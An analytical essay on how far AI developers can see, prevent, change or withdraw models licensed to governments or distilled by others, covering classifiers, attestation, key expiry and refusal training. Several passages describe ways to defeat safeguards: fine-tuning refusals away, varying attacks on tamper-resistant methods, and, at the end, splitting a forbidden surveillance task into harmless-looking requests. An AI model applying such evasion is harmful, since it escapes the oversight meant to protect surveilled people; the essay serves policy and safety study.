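# Can an AI developer keep control of a model after licensing it to a government or to those who distil it?

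## What does control over a licensed model consist of?

Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, supplied a version of it to the US Department of War (the Pentagon) on terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these terms were "a purely contractual limit" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

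A licence permits a licensee, such as a government, company or contractor, to use a model on agreed terms. What the developer can do afterwards depends partly on the wording of the licence and partly on physical facts, such as whose computers the model runs on. Practical control is what the developer can actually see, prevent, change, withdraw or limit, as distinct from what it has a right to demand.

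### How a model reaches its users

A trained language model consists mostly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. A computer runs a user's prompt through the weights to produce an output, such as an answer, some code or an instruction to another program. Anyone who holds a usable copy of the weights can run or retrain the model without asking anyone else.

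Hosting means running the model on particular computers. The host may be the developer, a cloud company that works with the developer, or the licensee. When the developer hosts, customers usually connect through an API, an interface that takes prompts and returns outputs over a network, and never receive the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers typically keep the most control over models they offer as hosted services and the least over models whose weights they release, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). When a licensee runs a private copy in its own data centre, the developer's control falls somewhere between the two, since the licensee holds the weights but the public doesn't.

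Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters without having a copy of the weights if the training ran on the developer's machines and the resulting model stayed there. *Structured access* (2022), an early account of how to offer models through controlled interfaces, appeared when OpenAI was already planning to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.

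Developers can restrict a model's uses through its weights, separate software and contracts. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines certain requests, and this effect is copied along with them. A classifier is a separate program that checks prompts or outputs and may flag or block them, but it works only if the host runs it. A usage policy is the developer's list of permitted and forbidden uses, which binds a customer through a contract. Instead of such a list, a government may ask for an "any lawful use" clause (worded as "all lawful purposes" in some contracts), which lets it use the model for any purpose the law permits.

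Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student usually learns from the teacher's outputs and sometimes from its reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer.

### Five powers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several controls available to a developer that hosts its own model: monitoring, rate limits (caps on how much a customer may send in a given time), detecting anomalous activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. Most of these give the developer one of four powers: to see how people use the model, to prevent a use, to change the model, or to withdraw it. If the model can be copied or distilled, the developer also needs the power to limit copies and models derived from it.

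Control includes being able to see what the licensee asks the model and what it returns. A developer that hosts the model can keep logs and notice, for example, when one account starts sending forty thousand near-identical questions a night. But it can't see beyond the outputs. If an analyst has the model summarise a thousand private messages, the developer can't tell from the text whether the analyst had a warrant. A developer that doesn't host the model may see nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once people have downloaded the weights, there is no central point from which the developer could observe their use. The developer can still look for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on its own comparable hosted models, or altered versions that other people host in public. These can reveal a class of misuse, but not what a particular ministry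 did on a particular day.

Preventing a use means making it fail, as opposed to learning of it or punishing it later, and it doesn't require anyone to be watching. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. The restriction had therefore taken effect before Anthropic knew about the problem, and on a customer it was not aimed at. A developer lacks this power if the licensee can retrain the refusals away or switch the classifier off, or if nobody trained the model to refuse that use in the first place.

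A developer can change a licensed model if it can alter or replace what the licensee is running. If the developer hosts the model, it can put a new version on its servers, and the licensee's next prompt goes to that version. A licensee that runs its own copy decides whether and when to install a new version. Claude doesn't take small patches as ordinary software does, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The developer influences a licensee with its own copy mainly before delivery, when it decides what the next version will be like.

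Withdrawing a model means stopping it from working, for one customer or for all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the result was in effect a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic had the power to withdraw the models but could not use it selectively. A developer cannot withdraw a model at all once its weights have leaked or been released. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats the impossibility of decommissioning such a model as a separate risk.

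The power to limit copies and derived models consists of keeping the weights from spreading and keeping people from using the outputs to train a substitute. A developer that never hands over the weights can keep them from spreading unless someone steals them, but a licensee with a usable copy can fine-tune it, compress it to run on cheaper machines, combine it with other models and pass on the result, all without the developer's knowledge. Even a developer that keeps the weights and hosts the model has less control over the use of outputs, because outputs are what it sells. *Structured access* suggests quotas on the number of queries a user may send, which slow the collection of training material but do nothing about outputs the user already has. Some developers also try to put identifying marks into a model so that they can trace models derived from it. These marks don't stop anyone from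 making or running a derived model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that they are harder to sustain when the weights are open.

A developer holds these powers over each copy of a model separately, so it can have all of them over one copy and none over another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that a developer loses its powers over a downloaded copy but keeps them over any copy it still hosts. If a cloud partner hosts the model, the developer has whatever the partner passes on, which may be full logs or only a monthly bill.

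### Owning a model, having a right, and being able to act

When people say that a developer "controls" its model, they often fail to distinguish three things. The developer may own the intellectual property, meaning whatever copyright, patents and trade secrets the law recognises in the model. It may have a contractual right, meaning that a particular licensee has promised to do or not do something. And it may have practical control, meaning that it can affect what happens on the computers running the model, which neither ownership nor a contract makes possible by itself. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, while intellectual property rights can also apply to people who have no agreement with the developer.

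An invented licence shows how far they can come apart. Suppose a developer called Larkspur licenses a model, Heron, to a country's interior ministry on these terms:

- Larkspur keeps all intellectual property in Heron and in any fine-tuned version of it.
- The ministry will not use Heron to identify people who attend demonstrations.
- The ministry will not copy or fine-tune Heron without Larkspur's written consent.
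- If the ministry breaks these terms, Larkspur may end the licence, and the ministry must then delete Heron within ten days.

Suppose a developer, Larkspur, licenses its model Heron to a government ministry. Larkspur delivers the weights on an encrypted drive with the key, and the ministry installs them in a data centre with no internet connection. Some months later, an official gives Heron a list of phone locations from the night of a protest and asks whose phones they were. Larkspur doesn't see the prompt. It did not train Heron to refuse such requests, which look much like ordinary police work, and the ministry runs no classifier. Larkspur can't update the model unless the ministry agrees to install the new version. If a journalist reports this use, Larkspur can end the licence, but that doesn't stop the ministry from running Heron, and Larkspur can't check whether every copy has been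 deleted. Larkspur owns Heron, and the ministry has broken a clear promise, so Larkspur can still try to persuade a court to order the ministry to stop. That would take time and require evidence held in the ministry's data centre.

If the licence stayed the same but Heron ran on Larkspur's own servers, Larkspur could read the logs and close the ministry's account the same afternoon. In an intermediate arrangement, the ministry could host the model and agree to send Larkspur its logs every week. Larkspur would then have some view of how the model is used, provided the logs are complete.

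Conversely, a developer can have practical control without the right to exercise it. For example, a developer that hosts the model may be able to cut off a customer that has paid its bills and broken no rules, even though the contract forbids this.

Real licences have the same weakness as Larkspur's. Some developers make people accept terms of service before downloading a model's weights, and these terms can restrict use, modification and onward sharing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* says this method has the advantage that the developer has to vet each user only once, but that in practice it often does little to prevent unauthorised use or distribution.

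A developer can sometimes turn a contractual right into practical control by training the restriction into the weights before delivering them. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a Pentagon decision to exclude Claude from its systems, reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is in tension with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means, though much of the difference seems to be about timing. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, and the appeals court relied on what Anthropic could do during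 training and, in theory, through later updates. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

### Governments and distillers

A government is an unusual licensee because it may be customer, regulator and lawmaker at once. As a customer, it can reject a developer's terms and buy from someone else. A US agency can go further and make a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products on national-security grounds. As a regulator, a government can order a developer to use the developer's own powers, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. As a lawmaker, it can change what an "any lawful use" clause permits without reopening the contract, because the clause permits whatever is legal at the time. Different people fill these roles, and they don't always agree. Judge Lin's court, which is also part of the US government, ruled largely against the Pentagon.

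A government also has its own reasons to want the developer's powers removed. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier with no intention of sabotage can still put operations at risk, because it can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to its use. These are the powers to withdraw, to change and to prevent. The risk is real, since a developer that can switch a model off in an emergency can also do so by mistake, or because another part of the government has told it to.

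A government that licenses a model goes on using that model, either through the developer's servers or from a copy of the developer's weights. A distiller uses the developer's model for a while as a teacher, to train a student model that has its own weights and runs without the teacher. Variant's *License to Distill*, an investor's analysis of the law, compares the teacher to a philosophy professor who spends years on a subject and then teaches it to students in one semester. If the developer closes the distiller's account, the distiller loses access to the teacher, but any student already trained keeps running, on computers the developer may not know about.

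Ownership also helps the developer less against distillation. Variant considers a developer's legal claims over training on its outputs relatively weak when they rest on the training alone, and expects disputes to depend on how the distiller got access to the outputs, for instance through fake accounts. A government licensee can also be a distiller. A ministry licensed to use a hosted model could save the answers and train a student model on them, and to the developer this might look like ordinary heavy use.

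## What can a developer see and stop once the model runs elsewhere?

A developer has the most control over a model when it runs on the developer's own servers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has refusal training, a usage policy, and software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. When a model moves to someone else's machines, such software tends to be the first safeguard the developer loses.

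### OpenAI's filters in a classified cloud

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems on 27 February 2026, the day the department broke with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "cloud-only deployment" with a "safety stack" that OpenAI runs itself. The safety stack is software that checks the model's inputs and outputs, and it includes classifiers that OpenAI can update. OpenAI said it would not supply models without safety training or install models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as the one aboard a drone. It also said that engineers with security clearances would work with the department and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

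If the system works as OpenAI described it, the company can respond to uses it did not foresee. For example, if analysts started feeding the model bulk location records, OpenAI could train a classifier to recognise such requests and switch it on without retraining the model, and presumably without waiting for the department to install anything.

OpenAI also argued that the cloud-only rule prevents its models from powering fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on the weapon itself. This is fairly persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but less so for decisions made before launch. A model in the cloud could rank a list of targets, and a much simpler program aboard the drone could later fly to the first one.

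In its post, OpenAI didn't say who owns the cloud, whether the classifiers block prompts or only flag them, who reads the flags, or whether the department can overrule them. Some of this may not have been settled. A few days later, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*). The parties had given themselves three months to settle matters including the technical safety mechanisms. The post is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of the safeguards it was already running.

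OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to a source in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'* (2026). This is compatible with the post, because a company can filter out a whole category of requests and still have no say over a particular strike.

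### Claude Gov on partners' platforms

Claude Gov is a set of Claude models that Anthropic made for national-security users. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to governments. The Decoder reported that in March 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute, the military was using Claude extensively in Palantir's Maven system in the war with Iran.

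According to Judge Lin's order of 27 August 2026, Anthropic can do almost nothing with a copy of Claude Gov once it is on the department's systems. Anthropic's part ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, it can't view prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The model is static, meaning it doesn't change or degrade on its own.

Claude Gov comes with a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block a prompt or affect the model's behaviour. If an official asked Claude Gov to sift the private messages of a million Americans, the monitor might record a very high score, but the model would answer or refuse just as it would without the monitor. The usage policy forbids the request, but only by contract.

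The department has much better access. Before it approves a new Claude model for operational use, the department and the cloud providers run security tests and evaluate the model with prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not perform or supervise these evaluations.

Anthropic can still learn from people how its model is being used. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who negotiated with Anthropic, complained that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation in a conversation with a software vendor that supports the department. Anthropic did not try to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company had no objection to it. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department phone the company whenever it wanted an exception to a usage restriction.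 Under that arrangement, Anthropic would have depended on the department to make the call.

Removing the model was up to the department. On 5 March 2026 its chief information officer told its branches to take Anthropic's products off all systems within 180 days. Some civilian agencies had moved faster, and the government's personnel office had blocked access to Claude at once.

The court's account rests largely on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it couldn't interfere. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", but this isn't independent evidence, because it comes from Anthropic too. The government's conduct is stronger evidence. The department and its contractors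 run the machines and could have shown the court a back door if they had found one. They did not rebut the declaration, and they relied on its description of the testing. In mid-March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he dropped the claim, and the government argued instead about what Anthropic might put into future versions.

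The evidence that OpenAI has control is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic lacks it. OpenAI wrote in its post that it could "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, the uses it forbids, meaning it would not have to take the department's word. Outsiders can read the contract language OpenAI published, but they can't see whether a classifier is running on a classified network, what it catches or what happens next. Even inside OpenAI, a cleared engineer who saw a forbidden use might not be allowed to describe it to executives who lack the right clearance.

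### Amodei's charge of "safety theater"

Amodei attacked OpenAI's arrangement in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which the news site The Information published in March 2026. He wrote that safeguards of this kind were, in military applications, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", according to The Decoder. The percentages were a general impression, and he offered no measurements to support them. He lost some support over the memo among people who had sympathised with Anthropic, and he apologised for it, Fortune (2026) reported. The memo's technical argument should be judged separately from its insults.

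Amodei argues that whether a use is forbidden often depends on facts that don't appear in the text. A model can't determine whether a human will review its answer before someone fires a weapon, whether a set of messages came from Americans or foreigners, or whether customers agreed to supply the data or a broker sold it. The user can also lie about any of this. Amodei adds that models refuse unreliably, and that users can often get round a refusal simply by misdescribing the data.

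He applied this to classifiers too. Anthropic had been offered one: Palantir had proposed to both companies a system that would supposedly block certain applications, and Amodei thought its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees. (A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its defence contracts.)

OpenAI argues that its classifiers, the model's refusals, the cleared staff and the contract each catch something, so together they protect better than a usage policy alone, even if none works perfectly. It wrote that other developers had reduced or removed their guardrails for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, and it claimed that its own agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. Six months later, Judge Lin's findings on Claude Gov largely supported this description of Anthropic's position, at least on monitoring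 and enforcement.

Amodei seems right about single prompts, and OpenAI seems right about the comparison. A classifier can tell almost nothing from a single request to summarise one message. A company that can see weeks of traffic can tell more, because mass surveillance requires many queries, and a long run of similar requests about people with US phone numbers is hard to disguise. This assumes that OpenAI keeps such records and that its staff are allowed to study them, neither of which it confirmed in the post. Use in autonomous weapons is harder to detect because it depends on what somebody does after reading the output, which more traffic doesn't reveal. "Safety theater" therefore seems too harsh a description for surveillance, but more accurate for weapons.

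### Weights on the customer's own machines

OpenAI's cloud-only rule applies to only one agreement. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was running on the laboratory's own supercomputer, Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The NNSA (2025), the part of the US Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, confirmed this. OpenAI had said that it would work with Microsoft on the installation and researchers at three national laboratories would share the model.

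A model can't run on Venado's chips unless its weights are in their memory, so a working copy must have been inside the laboratory's network. Much less is public about OpenAI's terms for allowing this. The laboratory did not say in its announcement whether the weights were encrypted, whether a classifier was running, whether OpenAI's staff could see any logs, or how OpenAI could end the arrangement. OpenAI may have kept some control, but it would have to work inside a network that the laboratory runs.

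Google has published far more about how it installs Gemini models in customers' buildings. When Google announced the product in 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model available in this form, and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models that way. The Venado case suggests that OpenAI was willing to make an exception for a nuclear laboratory. Google's early customers included three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*.

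The product, Google Distributed Cloud, comes in two versions. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes one as "air-gapped", meaning fully disconnected, on hardware that Google supplies. The other runs on the customer's own hardware and stays connected so that Google can manage the software. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) reported that the US government had already authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work by April 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the customer gets the audit logs and the tools for detecting harmful content and enforcing policy. A ministry could therefore use those tools to enforce its own rules on its staff, but Google can't count on them to make the ministry follow Google's rules.

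The connected version gives Google unusual power over a machine it doesn't own. The machine must continually send Google proof, over the internet, that it is running the approved software. If this signal, called a heartbeat, stops for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until the signal returns, according to Google Cloud. Google presents the mechanism as a way to protect the weights and the customer's prompts, and describes the shutdown as the result of a failed connection. But Google could presumably also cause a shutdown by refusing to accept the heartbeat.

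Google has no such power over its open-weight Gemma models, although they run on the same platform as Gemini.

| Arrangement | Real deployment | See its use | Prevent a use | Change it | Withdraw it | Limit copies and derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Commercial Claude | Prompts and outputs | Refusals and real-time safeguards | Yes | Yes | Keeps the weights; outputs can still train a student |
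| Cloud with the developer's filters | OpenAI at the Pentagon, by OpenAI's account | Partly, through classifiers and cleared staff | Refusals and classifiers that OpenAI updates | Filters yes; model not stated | Right to terminate; technical means not stated | No copies on edge devices; otherwise not stated |
| Partner's classified cloud | Claude Gov | No | Only refusals trained in before delivery | Only by offering a replacement | No | Depends on the partner and the department |
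| Customer's machine, connected | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Little; the data stay with the customer | Refusals and whatever Google builds into the software | Yes, Google manages the software | Probably, within about 30 minutes | Encryption hides the weights; outputs are unprotected |
| Customer's machine, disconnected | Air-gapped Gemini | No; the customer has the logs | Refusals and whatever Google builds into the software | Only when the customer accepts a new version | Not remotely | Encryption hides the weights; outputs are unprotected |
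| Customer's supercomputer on a classified network | OpenAI's o3 on Venado | Not stated | Refusals; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Open weights | Gemma | No | Refusals, until someone trains them away | No | No | Licence terms only |

A developer's control depends less on who owns the building than on whether the machine needs something from the developer to keep running, so control doesn't fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. Google can probably stop a connected copy of Gemini in a customer's own building, while Anthropic can't stop Claude Gov in a data centre run by its own business partner.

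### Encrypted weights and remote attestation

Normally, whoever administers a computer can read everything in its memory, including a model's weights. Confidential-computing hardware encrypts a program's memory and keeps the keys inside the processor, so that the administrator sees only scrambled data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide from the company that makes most of the chips for AI, explains how a developer can use this to deliver a model to a customer it doesn't fully trust:

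1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares the software that will run them.
2. When the customer starts the machine, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it. Sending this proof to someone elsewhere is called remote attestation.
3. A key-release service compares the fingerprint with those the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the key.
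4. The weights become readable, but only inside the encrypted memory.

Larkspur, the invented developer that licensed its model Heron to a ministry, could have used this to keep a filter in place by putting a classifier into the approved software. If the ministry's technicians removed the classifier, the fingerprint would change, the service would withhold the key and Heron would not start. The ministry also couldn't fine-tune Heron, since it couldn't read the weights, but it could still distil Heron by training another model on its answers.

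The design doesn't let the developer see how the model is used, though. In NVIDIA's division of roles, the customer decides what goes into the model, where the outputs go and which logs to keep, and the developer gets no access to the customer's operational logs. Larkspur could be sure that its classifier was running without learning what it had caught. Attestation proves only which software is running, so the fingerprint is the same whether the ministry is translating a trade treaty or identifying protesters.

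Many parties have to cooperate. The chip makers must build the hardware and vouch for its signatures, the operator must run it in the right mode, someone must run the key-release service, and the customer must accept software it can't alter. Customers of Google's connected version must buy a particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA chips, subscribe to an Intel service that helps verify the machine, and let a Google technician in to install the software.

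Attestation was a normal cloud feature by 2026. According to Google Cloud, a customer in one cloud can use the attestation result to unlock keys held in another. Customers have reason to want attestation too, because it lets them check that a known version of the software is running before they send it sensitive data.

Vendors claim more than the hardware supports. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reported that even someone who physically holds a disconnected Gemini machine from Cirrascale, a US cloud company, can't get at the weights. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the model lives only in volatile memory, which empties when the power goes off, and that the machine disables itself if anyone tampers with its protections. He did not explain how a disconnected machine gets the model back after a power cut. NVIDIA is more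 careful, and says that confidential computing does not protect against physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from signs such as timing or power use. A bank is unlikely to try either, but a government that owns the machine can have its best laboratory work on it for as long as it likes.

### Keys that expire

A key delivered once gives the developer control only at the start, because the machine can keep running afterwards. For the developer to be able to withdraw a model, permission to use the model must expire unless someone renews it. The running software must also enforce the deadline by wiping the key or stopping the model. Expiry therefore depends on attestation, because without it the customer could install software that ignored the deadline. Google's 30-minute rule is a version of this that customers can already buy.

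The length of the permission limits both how long a model can run against the developer's wishes and how long an innocent customer can be disconnected before the model stops. Suppose Heron's permission lasts 30 days and Larkspur decides to withdraw the model the day after a renewal. The ministry can keep using Heron for another 29 days. If the permission lasted 30 minutes, Larkspur could stop Heron almost at once, but Heron would also stop if a digger cut the ministry's cable for an hour.

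Disconnected networks make this harder. Someone would have to carry each renewal in by hand, and the machine would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back. Google describes its heartbeat only for the connected version. For customers who never connect, Cirrascale offers to replace the whole server when a new model comes out. This lets a developer update the model and perhaps get the old server back, but only if the customer hands it over.

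### Independent audit

An auditor can check whether the approved software does what the developer claims, who may change the key-release rules, and whether anyone reads the logs, none of which a fingerprint can show. The auditor needs access to the developer's code and the customer's premises. On a classified network, the government would also have to give the auditor security clearance and decide what the auditor could publish.

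Audits of this kind exist for commercial services. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, examined Private AI Compute, a Google system designed to process phone users' AI requests in the cloud without letting Google read them. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days examining the encrypted channels, the AI safety modules and the servers running the model. The confidential-computing platform built on AMD's chips was outside the audit's scope. Google called the outside validation a foundational step and planned ways to allow deeper independent checks.

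An audit like this can show that a design is sound and that the auditors found no serious flaw in the parts they examined, but not what a customer later did with the system. OpenAI's post mentioned no outside auditor for the Pentagon's models. According to Judge Lin's description, the department and the cloud providers tested the models to protect the department. Someone auditing for the developer would ask different questions, such as whether the prompts with the highest risk scores had broken the usage policy.

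### The off-switch as a danger

In his March declaration for the Pentagon, Michael warned of grave risks if Anthropic were to interfere during an operation by "shutting off access to the model or altering its functionality", a point he later dropped. Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing either. If it had sealed Claude Gov in encrypted hardware with a 30-minute heartbeat, it could have enforced its usage policy, but the same control would have made Michael's fear reasonable.

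A connected model could stop working even if the developer isn't hostile. An enemy could disable it by attacking the key-release service or the cable leading to it. The developer could go bankrupt or make a mistake with a certificate, or its own government could order it to cut off access. After the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off every foreign national from two models in June 2026, a foreign ministry with a connected American model has to consider that a decision in Washington could stop the model within the hour.

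The customer can also stop the model. NVIDIA notes that the operator of a confidential machine can always cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the model. So the hardware can stop the customer from reading or altering a model, but it can't force the customer to keep using it.

The developer's control therefore depends largely on who runs the key-release service. NVIDIA treats this as a separate role that neither the developer nor the operator has to fill. If Larkspur runs it, Larkspur can withdraw Heron. A third party that both sides trust could require evidence of a breach before letting a key lapse, but both sides would then be exposed to its mistakes and to anyone who bribed its administrators. A military customer would probably insist on running the service itself. The encryption would still protect the weights from thieves and from the military's own contractors, but the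 developer could no longer use it to stop the military.

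## Does refusal training hold when the customer wants the refusals gone?

Claude Gov's monitor can't block a prompt, so anything the model refuses to do on a classified network, it refuses because of how Anthropic trained it before delivery. Refusal training is the only technical safeguard a developer can send with a bare copy of the weights, and the customer may not want that safeguard.

### How developers train refusals

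Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. At this stage, the model will continue a request for a nerve agent about as readily as a harmless one. It learns to refuse in later rounds of training, which usually combine several methods.

In the simplest method, people write prompts with good answers, some of which politely decline, and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers. In preference training, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which answers raters like, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score well. Raters can reward a refusal to explain nerve agents and penalise a refusal to explain aspirin, so how cautious the model becomes depends on the instructions the developer gives the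 raters.

Written principles can replace much of the human rating. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a short list of principles. The model then judged pairs of answers by the same principles, and those judgements replaced human ratings of harmfulness.

All of this training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model has the refusals. They come from a learned tendency to decline requests that resemble the ones the model declined in training, not from a list of banned subjects that someone could delete.

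A safeguard on the developer's server is easier to change than a trained refusal. In June 2026, after complaints that Anthropic was silently downgrading some requests to its model Fable 5, the company announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could promise the change within the week because it ran the software, whereas correcting a trained refusal would have required new weights.

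### Who is trying to get past the refusal?

An ordinary user can only choose what to type. Refusals work fairly well against users who ask plainly, but less well against those who keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them minutes on one model and hours on another released about six months later. Some of that improvement probably came from classifiers, which a licensee with its own copy of the model might not run.

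A licensee with fine-tuning access can do more, because further training can weaken or remove refusals. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this for GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than a dollar. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals somewhat, so a ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own casework could lose some refusals without meaning to. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. If the training happens on the developer's machines, the developer can also inspect the data and test the result before the customer uses it.

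Someone who holds usable weights can retrain them in private, as many times as necessary. Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards, including refusals, survive this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, a simulated attacker retrains a temporary copy of the model to undo the safeguard, and the method then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. On a model with eight billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning in many of the tests. The method was much better at suppressing dangerous knowledge than at preserving refusals. After an attack, the protected model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests, only a modest improvement on other methods. The protection also made the model worse at ordinary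 questions.

Even the better results were fragile. Later in 2024, Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues retested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack could defeat the safeguards. In some cases, putting the training data in a different random order was enough. A safeguard that withstands 28 attacks in testing may still fail against another, and whoever holds the weights can choose which attack to use.

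*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them filtered documents about biological threats out of the training data. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. By their measure, this was more than ten times better than safeguards added after the main training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

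This is the most encouraging result for a developer that gives up its weights, but it has limits. The models were small, and the filter's designers had to know in advance what to remove. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information that someone put into its prompt, for instance through a search tool or, in a government's case, by pasting in its own biological files.

When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that their refusals would not last. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's case for release therefore rested largely on what the model could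 do without its refusals. That argument gets harder to make as models improve, and it depends on OpenAI's own tests.

None of these defences suits the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out at the Pentagon. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still sell a useful model. But mass surveillance requires reading, summarising, matching names and writing short programs, and a model that couldn't do those things would have no customers. For such uses, the developer has to rely on the model refusing to use skills it has, and a determined holder of the weights can train it to stop refusing.

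Encrypted hardware would limit a ministry to the access an ordinary user has, but the ministry would have unlimited time and nobody watching.

### What a refusal cannot know

Even if nobody can remove a model's refusals, something in the prompt has to trigger them, and the prompt often leaves out the facts that make a use forbidden, as Amodei argued in his memo. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, proposes as one remedy that Claude imagine the same message coming from a thousand different people and choose the response that would be best across all of them.

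This works well for a question about nerve agents, where a few malicious senders could do enormous harm, but badly for surveillance. If a thousand people ask for a summary of some messages, almost all have an ordinary reason, so the best policy is to write the summary, which means an agency reading everyone's mail gets one too.

Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has learned from its earlier trouble and trains Heron to refuse any request to identify people at a demonstration. A unit in the ministry wants exactly that. Its staff divide the work among themselves:

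1. A clerk asks Heron to put the addresses and phone numbers in a purchased customer file into a standard format.
2. A programmer asks for code that lists which devices were near a given point between two given times.
3. An analyst asks Heron to match rows in two tables that probably refer to the same person.
4. A colleague asks for a one-line summary of each person's public posts.
5. A manager asks Heron to sort the final table and draft a cover note.

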